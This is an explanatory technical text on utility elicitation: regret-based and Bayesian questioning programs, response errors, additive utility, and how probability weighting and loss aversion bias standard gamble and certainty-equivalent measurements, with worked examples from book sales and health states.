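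The last column is less reassuring. A low average does not protect a woman whose preferences are unusual, which is the argument for minimax regret. The prior was also crude because, with only 51 women, the researchers had to treat the utilities of different outcomes as independent, although a woman's utilities for two outcomes that both involve a miscarriage are probably related.

Averaging over utility functions also depends on the scale of each function, which is arbitrary. Suppose two utility functions are equally likely. Option A is worth 0.6 under the first and 0.3 under the second, and option B is worth 0.3 and 0.5. A has the higher average, 0.45 against 0.40. Doubling the second function changes none of the choices it implies, but B now has the higher average, 0.65 against 0.60. Giving the best outcome 1 and the worst 0 under every utility function fixes the scale by convention. This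 in effect assumes that the difference between best and worst matters equally whichever function is the true one. Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, accepts that expected expected utility needs some assumption of this kind. Comparisons of regret across utility functions need one too.

### Looking more than one question ahead

Boutilier's main concern was that value of information, like Wang and Boutilier's measures, is calculated only one question ahead. This can stop a program from asking any questions.

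In Boutilier's example, six outcomes form a ring. The person likes one pair of neighbours, each worth about 0.95, and the other four outcomes are worth about 0.05. Each of the six neighbouring pairs is equally likely to be the one the person likes. Six risky decisions each give an even chance of two neighbouring outcomes, and a seventh decision always gives a safe outcome worth about 0.75.

Each risky decision starts with an expected expected utility of 0.35, so the program would choose the safe one, which is worth 0.75. Suppose it asks about one outcome in the ring and learns that the person likes it. Two pairs remain possible. A risky decision that matches one of them is worth 0.95 if that pair is right and 0.5 if not, an average of 0.725, which is still below 0.75. The opposite answer helps even less. Each question on its own therefore has a value of zero, and the program asks nothing.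 Yet two or three questions are always enough to identify the pair, which raises the value of the best decision to 0.95. Boutilier subtracts 0.02 per question, so with no mistaken answers the program would gain 0.20 and lose at most 0.06.

Boutilier's solution was to treat elicitation as a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), a standard model of acting step by step without seeing the true state of the world. The hidden state is the person's utility function, and the program has a belief P about it. At each step, the program either stops and takes a decision d, or pays a cost c to ask a question q and updates P. The value of having belief P is the larger of these two quantities:

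- max over d of EEU(d, P)
- max over q of [γ × average of V(P after the answer) − c(q)]

EEU is expected expected utility, V is the value being defined, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. Because V also appears in the second line, a question's value includes the value of later questions it makes worth asking.

The equation has no convenient exact solution, so Boutilier's program computed an approximate one in advance. For a problem with four outcomes, this took more than three hours, but the program could then choose each question in a few hundredths of a second. However, the approximation was so inaccurate that the program often got stuck in a loop or asked nonsensical questions.

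### When an answer is wrong

*Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (Chen and Liu, 2026) cites evidence that people who face the same risky choice twice choose the same way about 75–85% of the time. If every answer has the same independent chance of being a mistake, that chance is 8–15%. At 10%, seven answers are slightly more likely than not to include a mistake.

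With hard bounds, a single mistake can exclude the true utility function. Suppose u($30) is 0.8, so the student should sell the book. The student misreads a question about a 50% chance of $80 and takes the gamble. The program sets the upper bound on u($30) to 0.5, recommends consigning and stops, because minimax regret is now zero. The actual regret is 0.1. Even if the program had continued, it would have asked only about values between 0 and 0.5, so it could never have reached the true value of 0.8. New methods still use hard bounds. Chen and colleagues rely on error-free answers, and so does the *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility Functions* (2026).

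A *response-error model* instead gives each possible answer a probability under each utility function. In Boutilier's version, every answer to a given type of question has a fixed chance of being wrong. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior probability of each range of values by the probability of the observed answer, and rescales the results to total 1. With a 10% error rate and the same uniform prior as before, the student's mistaken answer has this effect:

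| u($30) | Prior probability | Probability of taking the gamble | Product | Updated probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 to 1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

The mean of u($30) falls to 0.3, so the program still recommends consigning. But it still assigns a 6% probability to selling being better, so later answers can change its recommendation. If the student then takes the sure $30 twice at p = 0.7, the mean rises to 0.755 and the program switches to selling. One such answer would raise the mean only to 0.48, which is too low to change the recommendation, so a program that looks one question ahead would assign the question no value. This is Boutilier's problem again. The calculation assumes that the second answer is independent of the first. The second answer provides less evidence if the student remembers the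 first or misreads the question in the same way twice.

A fixed error rate is unrealistic, since people rarely get an easy choice wrong and often waver over a close one. Chen and Liu add a random error to the expected utility of each gamble, drawn from a bell-shaped but slightly lopsided distribution called the Gumbel. The probability of choosing gamble A over gamble B is then

1 / (1 + exp(−[EU(A) − EU(B)] / σ))

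where σ measures how erratic the person is. With σ = 0.05, someone picks the better gamble 88% of the time when the expected utilities differ by 0.1, but only 60% of the time when they differ by 0.02.

Chen and Liu use no prior over utility functions. They consider only functions that are increasing, concave and not too steep, and look for the function and the value of σ that make the observed answers most probable. The function affects this probability only through the utilities it gives to the amounts in the questions. The search is therefore a convex optimisation problem, which standard software can solve without stopping at a solution that is only locally best.

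They prove that the error in the estimate of u/σ at these amounts shrinks in proportion to √(N/K), where N is the number of different amounts and K the number of answers. With the amounts fixed, halving the error takes four times as many answers. The questions also have to be varied enough, because if they leave some combination of utilities untested, more answers to the same questions will not reveal it. The bound is too loose to show how many questions a program needs, since its constant exceeds 10⁸⁷ with the settings in their own simulations.

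The simulations used an artificial person with σ = 10. Since utilities run from 0 to 1, this person picks the better gamble at most 52.5% of the time. With 50 amounts, the error kept falling as the number of questions rose to 5,000, and fell faster when the program assumed an increasing, concave function. With 200 amounts and 1,000 varied questions, the largest error in u/σ averaged 0.154, compared with 0.236 for less varied questions. Both averages exceed the full range of the true values of u/σ, which run from 0 to 0.1. The simulations support the theory, but they are a poor guide to how many questions a real person would have to answer, because real people are far more consistent.

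Response-error models are designed for random mistakes. If a person departs from expected utility in the same direction every time, more answers only narrow the program's estimate around the wrong utilities.

### One attribute at a time

Many outcomes are combinations of attributes. A flight, for example, has a length, price, departure time, number of stops and amount of legroom. If each attribute has four levels, there are 1,024 possible flights, which is too many to ask about one by one, even with a prior.

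The usual shortcut is *additive utility*, in which each attribute makes its own contribution:

u(flight) = λ₁v₁(length) + λ₂v₂(price) + λ₃v₃(departure time) + …

Each v runs from 0 for the attribute's worst level to 1 for its best, and each λ is a weight for how much the attribute matters.

Suppose the flights on offer take between 6 and 14 hours. To find v₁ for a 9-hour flight, the program asks the person to choose between 9 hours for sure and a gamble that gives 6 hours with probability p and 14 hours otherwise. All three flights have the same price, departure time and other attributes. Someone who is indifferent at p = 0.7 has v₁(9 hours) = 0.7. This is a standard gamble query about one attribute. Braziunas and Boutilier (2007), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, explain that this helps because people find it hard to take more than five or six attributes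 into account at once.

To find out how much length matters compared with price, the program still has to ask about whole flights. It can ask the person to choose between a flight with the best length but the worst level of everything else, and a gamble between the best and worst flights overall. If the person is indifferent when the gamble has a 30% chance of the best flight, λ₁ is 0.3. Shortening any flight from 14 hours to 9 then adds 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 to its utility. For the 1,024 flights, the program has to learn ten values of v and four independent weights instead of 1,022 utilities.

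Additive utility requires that the person cares about the chance of each level of each attribute, but not about which levels occur together. Compare two gambles:

- an even chance of a 6-hour morning flight or a 14-hour night flight
- an even chance of a 6-hour night flight or a 14-hour morning flight

Both gambles give an even chance of each flight length and each departure time, so someone with an additive utility function is indifferent between them. But a person who can sleep on a long night flight and arrives exhausted from a short one prefers the first gamble.

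*Generalised additive utility* allows for this by adding up contributions from groups of attributes, which may overlap. For example, one group could contain length and departure time, and another length and legroom. The overlap makes questions harder to interpret because a group's contribution has no meaning on its own. The program could add any amount that depends only on length to one group's contribution and subtract it from the other's without changing any flight's utility.

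Braziunas and Boutilier solve this by fixing a reference level for each attribute. When the program asks about length and departure time, it holds legroom at its reference level, because legroom shares a group with length. The price can be anything, as long as it is the same in every option. When the program adds up the contributions, it subtracts anything that would be counted twice because groups overlap.

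They tested the method with simulated users on a car-rental problem with 26 attributes and 61 billion possible combinations. Using thirteen groups of at most five attributes reduced the problem to 378 unknown quantities. Questions about single groups cut average minimax regret from 0.30 to 0.05 in fewer than 40 questions, but only programs that also asked about whole cars reduced it to zero. Simple comparisons within a group, without probabilities, worked well for about the first ten questions. The researchers assumed the grouping was known, but a program would have to learn that from the person too.

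### Language models

All these programs ask questions in a fixed format, but a language model can ask them in ordinary words. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) uses one as a shopping assistant. The model proposes a limited number of questions, and the system picks the one with the highest *expected information gain*, which is how much the answer should reduce uncertainty about the customer. The questions chosen this way were more informative by this measure and made the system more likely to find the product the customer preferred.

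*Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) applies the same measure to a new user about whom the system knows nothing. Of 15 possible criteria, the system asks about the one, among those not yet covered, whose answer it calculates would most narrow down what kind of user this is. Its model of the user is simpler than expected utility because it treats each answer as a direct observation of the user's preference on that criterion, with no gamble to interpret.

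Information gain differs from value of information because it also counts uncertainty that doesn't affect the decision. With the student's uniform prior and no errors, a question at p = 0.5 has the largest possible information gain, 1 bit, while a question at p = 0.7 gains 0.88 bits. But the question at 0.7 is worth more to the student, 0.045 compared with 0.025.

Language models can also learn from choices. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), an assistant watches a user choose among three flights in each round and infers what the user cares about. The ideal assistant recommends the flight with the highest utility averaged over the preferences the user might have. This is expected expected utility, except that the options themselves carry no risk. The simulated user always chooses the flight with the highest utility. An assistant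 that assumes the same of real travellers again treats each choice as a hard bound on their preferences, so one careless choice reduces the probability of their true preferences to zero.

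## What a standard gamble shows when the user weights probabilities

The program can compute the wrong utilities for someone who follows prospect theory, even if they answer every question carefully, because it uses the probability stated in the question instead of the weight the person gives that probability.

### From probability to utility

Suppose a person regards every outcome as a gain. In the gamble of a standard gamble query, the best outcome ranks first, so its weight is w(p), and the worst gets what remains, 1 − w(p). With utilities scaled from 0 to 1, the gamble is therefore worth

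w(p) × 1 + (1 − w(p)) × 0 = w(p)

The sure outcome x has probability 1 and weight w(1) = 1, so it is worth u(x). The person takes the sure outcome if u(x) is above w(p), takes the gamble if it is below, and is indifferent when

u(x) = w(p)

The probability at which this happens is the person's *probability equivalent* for x. A program that assumes expected utility enters the probability equivalent directly as the utility of x. This makes p the *recorded utility*. The *underlying utility*, the one inside the model that generates the person's choices, is w(p). To get from the underlying utility to the recorded one, apply the inverse of the weighting function, w⁻¹, which leads from a weight back to the probability that carries it:

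recorded utility = w⁻¹(underlying utility)

Hines and Larson point out that a standard gamble query can only compare u(x) with w(p), so a program that does not know w may be unable to learn utilities this way.

Standard gamble answers about x do not show whether a person weights probabilities. With Tversky and Kahneman's γ of 0.61, a person whose underlying utility for x is 0.6 is indifferent at p = 0.79. Someone who maximises expected utility and values x at 0.79 is indifferent at the same probability, so the two give the same answer to every standard gamble query about x.

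### Too high for good outcomes, too low for poor ones

The recorded utility is right only where the weighting curve crosses the diagonal, which for γ = 0.61 is at about 0.34.

| Underlying utility | Recorded utility | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.12 | −0.08 |
| 0.30 | 0.27 | −0.03 |
| 0.40 | 0.46 | +0.06 |
| 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.15 |
| 0.60 | 0.79 | +0.19 |
| 0.70 | 0.89 | +0.19 |
| 0.80 | 0.95 | +0.15 |

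Above the crossing point, the person underweights the chance of winning, so the gamble needs a higher probability to match the sure outcome. The program records that probability as the outcome's utility, which is therefore too high. Below the crossing point, the person overweights the chance of winning, so a lower probability is enough and the recorded utility is too low. Recorded utilities can be too high by almost 0.20, when the underlying utility is about 0.65, but too low by no more than 0.09.

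The error also distorts the program's estimate of how a person values money. Under the curves that Tversky and Kahneman fitted to their students' choices, a sure $100 is as attractive as a 71% chance of $200. A program that assumes expected utility therefore assigns $100 a utility of 0.71, on a scale where $200 has a utility of 1, which implies that the first $100 is worth far more than the second. The fitted curves give $100 a utility of 0.54, close to the 0.5 of someone who values every dollar equally. Most of the apparent curvature arises because the person gives a 71% chance a weight of only 0.54.

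The error has practical consequences in medicine, where researchers use standard gambles to measure how bad an illness is. The scale usually runs from death to full health, so most conditions lie in its upper part. Wakker and Stiggelbout (1995), in *Explaining Distortions in Utility Elicitation through the Rank-Dependent Model for Risky Choices*, describe the standard gamble as the accepted "gold standard" but note that it overestimates people's aversion to risk and the utility of impaired health. Researchers had attributed this to a general dislike of gambling. Wakker and Stiggelbout show that rank-dependent weights, the kind prospect theory uses, can explain the overestimates and offer a way to correct them.

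When a standard gamble overstates the utility of impaired health, it understates the benefit of treatment. Suppose a patient's underlying utility for a chronic condition is 0.80. The table gives a recorded utility of 0.95, so a program that compares treatments would value a complete cure at 0.05 instead of 0.20. It would then reject a curative operation with a 10% risk of death, even though, by the patient's underlying utilities, the operation is worth 0.90 and living with the condition is worth 0.80.

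This calculation treats every outcome as a gain. A patient may instead see death as a loss from present health, in which case loss aversion also affects their answers. *A new explanation for the difference between time trade-off utilities and standard gamble utilities* (Bleichrodt, 2002) concludes that the combined bias in standard gamble utilities is still upward.

The size of the error depends on the person's weighting function, and estimates of the typical function differ. Wu and Gonzalez (1996), in *Curvature of the Probability Weighting Function*, tested its shape using conditions on preferences that do not require a particular formula. They also found a curve that is concave at low probabilities and convex at higher ones, changing at about 0.40. But they estimated γ at 0.71, which means milder weighting than Tversky and Kahneman's 0.61.

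### The textbook again

Suppose the student with the textbook has an underlying utility of 0.6 for $30 and weights probabilities with γ = 0.61. Consigning has an expected utility of 0.7, which is 0.1 higher than selling.

The program first offers a choice between $30 for sure and a 50% chance of $80. The gamble is worth w(0.5) = 0.42 to the student, who takes the $30. The program sets the lower bound on u($30) to 0.5, which is correct. It then asks about a 70% chance. That gamble is worth w(0.7) = 0.53, so the student takes the $30 again, and the program raises the lower bound to 0.7. The feasible set now runs from 0.7 to 1 and no longer contains the true value. Minimax regret is zero, so the program stops and recommends selling, with a guarantee that no other decision could be better. By expected utility, the actual regret is 0.1. (Whether the student is wrong to sell by any other standard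 is a separate question.)

A program that kept asking would settle on 0.79 and give the same advice. Only some answers, though, can exclude the true utility:

| Query and answer | Program's conclusion | What the answer implies for γ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| p = 0.7, takes the sure outcome | u(x) is at least 0.7 | u(x) is at least 0.53 |
| p = 0.7, takes the gamble | u(x) is at most 0.7 | u(x) is at most 0.53 |
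| p = 0.1, takes the sure outcome | u(x) is at least 0.1 | u(x) is at least 0.19 |
| p = 0.1, takes the gamble | u(x) is at most 0.1 | u(x) is at most 0.19 |

The conclusions in the second and third rows are true but weaker than they could be. Those in the first and last rows are too strong. So if the student takes the gamble at 0.7, the program can safely recommend consigning. A recommendation to sell, however, is wrong whenever u($30) is between 0.53 and 0.7. If every value of u($30) from 0 to 1 is equally likely, about one student in six falls in that range. The most any of them loses is just under 0.17.

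When the chance of a sale is small, the program makes the opposite mistake. Suppose the store offers $8 for an obscure book that has a 10% chance of selling for $80, and the student's utility for $8 is 0.13. The student gives the chance of a sale a weight of w(0.1) = 0.19 and, since this exceeds 0.13, takes the gamble. The program concludes that the utility of $8 is at most 0.1 and recommends consigning the book, although selling it to the store has the higher expected utility.

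The first example also depends on γ. With Wu and Gonzalez's estimate of 0.71, w(0.7) rises to 0.599. A student with u($30) = 0.6 is then indifferent at a probability of almost exactly 0.70, and so is very close to giving the answer that leads to the right advice.

If the program had the student's weighting function, it could enter w(p) wherever it now enters p. *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility* (Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker, 2001) proposes quantitative corrections for probability equivalents. Even a correction with the wrong parameter can lead to the right recommendation. If the program corrects the first student's 0.79 with γ = 0.71 instead of 0.61, it gets 0.67, which is still too high but below 0.7, so it recommends consigning.

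### How often the guarantee failed in simulation

Hines and Larson tested Wang and Boutilier's method on a simulated user who follows prospect theory. There were four outcomes, namely nothing, two intermediate amounts and 3,500. The researchers varied the intermediate amounts in steps of 50. The program had to pick one of two decisions:

- a 95% chance of the larger intermediate amount, otherwise nothing
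- an 85% chance of 3,500, otherwise nothing

The user had Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters for gains and made no random mistakes. The program chose its queries by expected improvement and stopped when minimax regret was at most 0.01. Hines and Larson then measured how far the actual regret exceeded the minimax regret, which was supposed to be its upper bound.

| Excess over the guaranteed limit | Share of runs |
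|---|---|
| None | 68.5% |
| Up to 0.1 | 19% |
| 0.1 to 0.15 | 8.5% |
| More than 0.15 | 4% |

The guarantee therefore failed in nearly a third of the runs. For example, in a run with 2,500 as the larger intermediate amount, the program recorded the utility of 2,500 as 0.922, although its underlying utility was 0.744.

| Rule for valuing the decisions | 95% chance of 2,500 | 85% chance of 3,500 |
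|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, underlying utilities | 0.707 | 0.850 |
| Prospect theory, underlying utilities | 0.590 | 0.654 |
| Expected utility, recorded utilities | 0.876 | 0.850 |

The program recommends the 95% chance of 2,500. Expected utility and prospect theory both favour the other option, so the user would have chosen better without the program. In the textbook example, the program at least agreed with the student's own choice, because the decision was itself a standard gamble. Here the query compared 2,500 for sure with a gamble, and the program counted part of the appeal of certainty as utility for 2,500. It then applied that utility to a decision in which 2,500 is not certain.

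Repeating the calculation for every amount shows that the program goes wrong when the underlying utility of the larger intermediate amount is between about 0.705 and 0.895, or amounts from roughly 2,350 to 3,080. The largest possible loss is about 0.18. Counting the pairs of amounts on the grid that fall in this range gives almost the same percentages as Hines and Larson's.

The count is also one reason the failure rate is weak evidence of how often real users would get bad advice. The smaller intermediate amount occurs in neither decision, so it affects the rate only through the number of pairs in the grid. Hines and Larson also chose decisions with probabilities close to 1 because the two models differ most near 0 and 1, and a different pair of decisions would have produced a different rate. The experiment does show that the guarantee can fail badly for a user with ordinary parameters.

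### A wider search, and a slip in it

Hines later looked at many pairs of decisions. Each pair had this form:

- decision d gives the best outcome with probability p, and otherwise an intermediate outcome x₁
- decision d′ gives another intermediate outcome x₂ with probability p′, and otherwise the worst outcome

Both probabilities ran from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, which makes 81 pairs. For each pair, Hines searched for utilities of x₁ and x₂, and a plausible γ, that would make the program pick the worse decision even after enough questions to reduce minimax regret to zero. Taking 0.71 as the mean of γ and 0.1 as its standard deviation, he found such a case for 44% of the pairs. The largest error was 0.215 when γ was within one standard deviation of the mean, 0.315 within two, and 0.444 within three. Prelec's weighting function gave the same 44% and somewhat smaller errors, with a maximum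 of 0.155 within one standard deviation.

These error sizes are based on a mistake. Hines correctly derives the value of the gamble as w(p), but then takes the recorded utility of an outcome to be w(u(x)). If the person is indifferent when u(x) = w(p), the program records p, which is w⁻¹(u(x)). The search applied the weighting function instead of its inverse, so it made good outcomes look worse than they are, whereas recording p as the utility actually makes them look better.

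The difference changes which cases go wrong. The first case below produces the reported maximum of 0.215, and the second goes wrong under the correct formula. Both use γ = 0.61.

| | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|
| p and p′ | 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.7 and 0.9 |
| Underlying utilities of x₁ and x₂ | 0.10 and 0.85 | 0.10 and 0.60 |
| Expected utilities of d and d′ | 0.550 and 0.765 | 0.730 and 0.540 |
| Program's values using w(u(x)) | 0.593 and 0.588 | 0.756 and 0.426 |
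| Program's values using w⁻¹(u(x)) | 0.515 and 0.876 | 0.709 and 0.712 |

In the first case, a program that actually asked standard gamble queries would correctly choose d′. In the second, it would choose d′ by a narrow margin and lose 0.19. When the inverse is used, this is the largest loss on Hines's grid within one standard deviation. The errors for more extreme weighting come from the same formula, so they also need to be recalculated.

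The second case depends on a recorded utility of 0.03 for x₁, slightly outside the range of probabilities for which Tversky and Kahneman recommend their formula. A similar case within that range has underlying utilities of 0.15 and 0.65 and the same two probabilities. The program records 0.06 and 0.85, picks d′ and loses 0.16. So the slip changes the examples and slightly lowers the maximum, but Hines's main conclusion still holds: a program cannot safely ignore probability weighting.

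### Decisions that are immune

The 44% figure also holds under the correct formula, since it doesn't depend on the details of the weighting function. Hines noticed that the percentage was the same for every range of γ and for both formulas, and suggested that some decisions are unaffected by probability weighting. This happens when one decision *dominates* the other. If p is at least as large as p′, decision d is at least as likely to give the best outcome as d′ is to give x₂. Otherwise d gives x₁, which is no worse than the worst outcome. Decision d is therefore at least as good as d′ whatever the utilities of x₁ and x₂ are. This is true of 45 of the 81 pairs. In the other 36 (44%), p′ is larger than p, and all of them can go wrong under the correct formula too.

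The same argument covers decisions with any number of outcomes. Because w is strictly increasing from 0 to 1, so is its inverse, and the recorded utilities keep the outcomes in the right order, with only the spacing between them wrong. If one decision is at least as likely as another to produce each outcome or a better one, it has at least as high an expected utility under any utilities that keep this order, including the recorded ones. The recorded utilities also give the right choice between sure outcomes, because that choice depends only on the order.

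This protects the program mainly on pairs in which one decision dominates the other, and Hines remarks that nobody would bother to question a user about those. When he left them out and required x₂ to be better than x₁, an error was possible in all 36 remaining pairs. Those same 36 pairs made up 44% of the original set.

Even when neither option dominates, a decision can be safe for a particular person if the margin is wide enough. In the textbook example, the program gives the wrong advice only if the chance of a sale lies between the student's underlying utility for the $30, 0.6, and the recorded one, 0.79. It correctly advises taking the $30 when the chance is 50% and consigning the book when it is 90%. For a choice of this form with γ = 0.61, the loss can never exceed 0.20, the widest gap between a probability and its weight.

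## Why different elicitation methods give different utilities

A program can look for the point where a person is indifferent between a sure outcome and a gamble by varying either the gamble's probability or the sure outcome, while keeping everything else fixed. Someone who maximises expected utility reveals the same utility function either way, but most people reveal different ones, and probability weighting alone cannot explain the difference.

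### Two questions that should agree

For a gamble on the best and worst outcomes, let CE(p) be the certainty equivalent when the chance of the best outcome is p, and let PE(x) be the probability equivalent of a sure outcome x. Under expected utility, CE(p) = x and PE(x) = p both mean that u(x) = p. If CE(0.5) is $40, then PE($40) must be 0.5. A graph of the answers, with amounts on the horizontal axis and probabilities on the vertical, therefore shows the same curve for both questions.

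Probability weighting alone does not explain a gap between the two methods. If the person treats every outcome as a gain, both questions lead to u(x) = w(p), so the two sets of recorded utilities are wrong by the same amount.

Hershey and Schoemaker (1985), in *Probability Versus Certainty Equivalence Methods in Utility Measurement*, tested whether certainty and probability equivalents agree. Participants gave a certainty equivalent for a gamble and later named the probability that would make the gamble as good as that amount. A consistent person would name the original probability. The researchers also asked the questions in reverse order and tested gains and losses separately, for a total of four experiments. Answers were seriously inconsistent in all four, with probability equivalents giving systematically higher utilities. Hershey, Kunreuther and Schoemaker (1982), in *Sources of Bias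 in Assessment Procedures for Utility Functions*, had already found that people generally appear more willing to take risks when they give certainty equivalents.

Random mistakes can also make linked answers disagree. Suppose someone's true certainty equivalent for an even chance of $100 is $50, but they mistakenly say $40, which makes them look cautious. If they later give the correct probability equivalent for $40, which is 0.4, they no longer look cautious. Hershey and Schoemaker showed that such errors can bias a utility function, but not in the pattern they observed. Of six other explanations, including anchoring and regret, only a change in the person's reference point could account for the pattern alone.

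Certainty equivalents can also disagree with each other. McCord and de Neufville (1986), in *Lottery Equivalents*, object that the utilities they produce depend on the probability in the gambles. Here probability weighting is enough to cause trouble. Imagine a person who values every dollar up to $100 equally and weights probabilities with γ = 0.61:

- A program that uses even chances learns that a 50% chance of $100 is as good as $42, and records a utility of 0.5 for $42. Further even-chance questions between amounts it has already placed lead to a utility of about 0.60 for $51.
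- A program that uses 90% chances learns that a 90% chance of $100 is as good as $71, and records 0.9 for $71. It then learns that a 90% chance of $71 is as good as $51, and records 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for $51.

The underlying utility of $51 is 0.51. The second program does worse partly because it bases its second question on its first answer, so errors accumulate. McCord and de Neufville also criticise this practice, which they call chaining.

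### The sure outcome as reference point

Hershey and Schoemaker's explanation is that when people have to adjust one option until it is as good as another, they may take an outcome of the fixed option as their reference point. In a probability-equivalent question, the reference point is then the sure outcome. The gamble's best outcome is a gain and its worst is a loss, so loss aversion makes the gamble less attractive. In a certainty-equivalent question, the gamble is fixed, and the reference point is its worst or best outcome. The outcomes are then all gains or all losses, so loss aversion doesn't affect the comparison.

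The formula for a corrected utility follows from this assumption. Let u measure how good the outcomes are in themselves, from 0 to 1, and let λ be the extra weight on losses. Write w⁺ for the weighting function for gains and w⁻ for the one for losses. Compared with the sure outcome x, the gamble offers a gain of 1 − u(x) with probability p and a loss of u(x) with probability 1 − p. The person is indifferent when the two balance:

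w⁺(p) × (1 − u(x)) = λ × w⁻(1 − p) × u(x)

Solving for u(x) gives

u(x) = w⁺(p) / (w⁺(p) + λw⁻(1 − p))

With λ = 1 and no probability weighting, this formula reduces to u(x) = p, the answer under expected utility. With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, a stated probability of 0.90 gives w⁺(0.90) = 0.712 and w⁻(0.10) = 0.170. Multiplying w⁻(0.10) by λ = 2.25 gives 0.383, so the utility is 0.712 / (0.712 + 0.383) = 0.65, whereas the program would have recorded 0.90.

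| Stated probability equivalent | Corrected for weighting only | Corrected for weighting and loss aversion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.90 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

For good outcomes, both biases raise the recorded utility. For poor ones they pull in opposite directions, and at 0.10 they almost cancel.

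The correction for a certainty equivalent is simpler. If the worst outcome is the reference point, u(x) = w⁺(p). If the best outcome is the reference point, λ multiplies both sides and cancels, leaving u(x) = 1 − w⁻(1 − p).

Loss aversion makes the bookstore's program less reliable. If the student already thinks of the $30 as theirs, choosing it over a 70% chance of $80 shows that its utility is at least 0.42, rather than at least 0.53. Advice to sell is then wrong for any utility between 0.42 and 0.70. If all utilities are equally likely, the advice is wrong for 28% of students, compared with 17% when probability weighting is the only bias.

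### Evidence that the reference point moves

Prospect theory does not specify where the reference point lies, so the correction needs separate evidence that the reference point moves with the question. Morrison (2000) tested this in *Expected Utility and the Endowment Effect* with 28 students at Nottingham. The students imagined four road injuries, such as losing a leg or becoming deaf, and a treatment that would either cure or kill them. For each injury, they gave a probability equivalent. They then started from the gamble they had just named and gave its certainty equivalent.

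In a later session, the students chose between each question's starting option and their own answer. If their answers were points of indifference, neither should have been more popular. But in the certainty-equivalent questions, 17 to 23 students preferred their own answer for each injury, while only one or two preferred the starting gamble. They seem to have asked for more than enough to give up the option they started with.

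The results for probability equivalents were weaker, with students clearly preferring their own answers for only two of the four injuries. This supports a moving reference point but fits poorly with the formula above, which puts loss aversion only in the probability-equivalent questions. Morrison's students seem to have become attached to the starting gamble as well.

Sprenger (2010), in *An Endowment Effect for Risk*, found a similar gap with real money. Sprenger ran sessions with 136 students at San Diego and randomly assigned each session one type of question. One group compared a fixed sure amount with gambles whose chance of winning $30 rose from line to line. The other compared a fixed gamble with rising sure amounts. The instructions used only the labels "Option A" and "Option B", to avoid suggesting that the students owned something. Each student received the result of one randomly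 selected choice.

The typical student was close to risk-neutral when the gamble was fixed. When the sure amount was fixed, most answers were risk-averse. The share of risk-averse answers was nearly twice as large, and the odds of one were between three and four times as high. Different students answered each type of question, so answering one type could not have influenced their answers to the other. The gap also appeared in a smaller experiment in which the same people answered both types.

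Sprenger notes that prospect theory with one unchanging reference point predicts no gap. He explains the results with a model by the economists Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin, in which the reference point can itself be a gamble. Someone who expects a gamble and is offered a sure amount sees that amount as a loss compared with the gamble's high result and a gain compared with its low one. The gamble involves the same mixture of gains and losses, because the person compares what it pays with what it might have paid. Under Sprenger's assumptions these effects cancel, and the person values the gamble at its average payoff however loss-averse they are.

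Someone who expects a sure $10, by contrast, sees winning nothing in a gamble on $30 or nothing as a loss. At the strength of loss aversion Sprenger estimated, they would need a 52% chance of the $30 to accept the gamble, although a 33% chance pays $10 on average. This model and the correction formula give the same explanation for why probability equivalents are too high, but they treat certainty equivalents differently.

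### The correction in use

In a 2001 experiment, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker tested their correction on people who had answered both types of question. They found the usual discrepancy under expected utility, and the correction removed it. They used Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, which came from other people's choices about money, so they had not tuned the correction to their own participants.

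The 48 participants in the analysis compared outcomes ranging from 0 to 40 years of life. In the certainty-equivalent questions, their median answer made 30 years for sure as good as a 90% chance of 40 years. In the probability-equivalent questions, it made 25 years for sure as good as that same chance. A program that assumes expected utility would therefore record a utility of 0.90 for both 25 and 30 years, as if the five additional years were worth nothing.

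| Years for sure | Type of question | Recorded utility | Corrected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Probability equivalent | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| 12 | Certainty equivalent | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| 25 | Probability equivalent | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| 30 | Certainty equivalent | 0.90 | 0.71 |

The recorded utility of 10 years is also higher than that of 12. After correction, utility rises with every step, and the answers from both types of question lie close to a single smooth curve.

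### Five methods and 65 students

Bleichrodt, Abellan-Perpiñan and colleagues (2005) ran a larger test in *Resolving Inconsistencies in Utility Measurement under Risk*, using five methods to measure the utility of two health states with 65 economics students at the University of Murcia. Each student used a different method in each of five sessions, at least a week apart. In state A, a person had some problems with walking and washing, moderate pain and moderate anxiety. In state B, the person was also unable to work, study or do their usual leisure activities.

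The table shows the questions about state A that used 38 years. A question mark stands for the value the student had to supply, and every failed gamble led to death. The second and third questions used the student's answer to the first as the chance of success. The utilities for state A, on a scale from death (0) to full health (1), follow from the median answers and the assumption that each additional year is worth the same.

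| Comparison | Median answer | Utility under expected utility | Utility under prospect theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 38 years in A for sure, or ? chance of 38 healthy years | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.44 |
| ? years in A for sure, or the same chance of 38 healthy years | 42 years | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 38 years in A for sure, or the same chance of ? healthy years | 46 years | 0.87 | 0.53 |
| 35% chance of 38 years in A, or ? chance of 38 healthy years | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.70 |
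| 35% chance of 38 years in A, or 35% chance of ? healthy years | 18 years | 0.47 | 0.47 |

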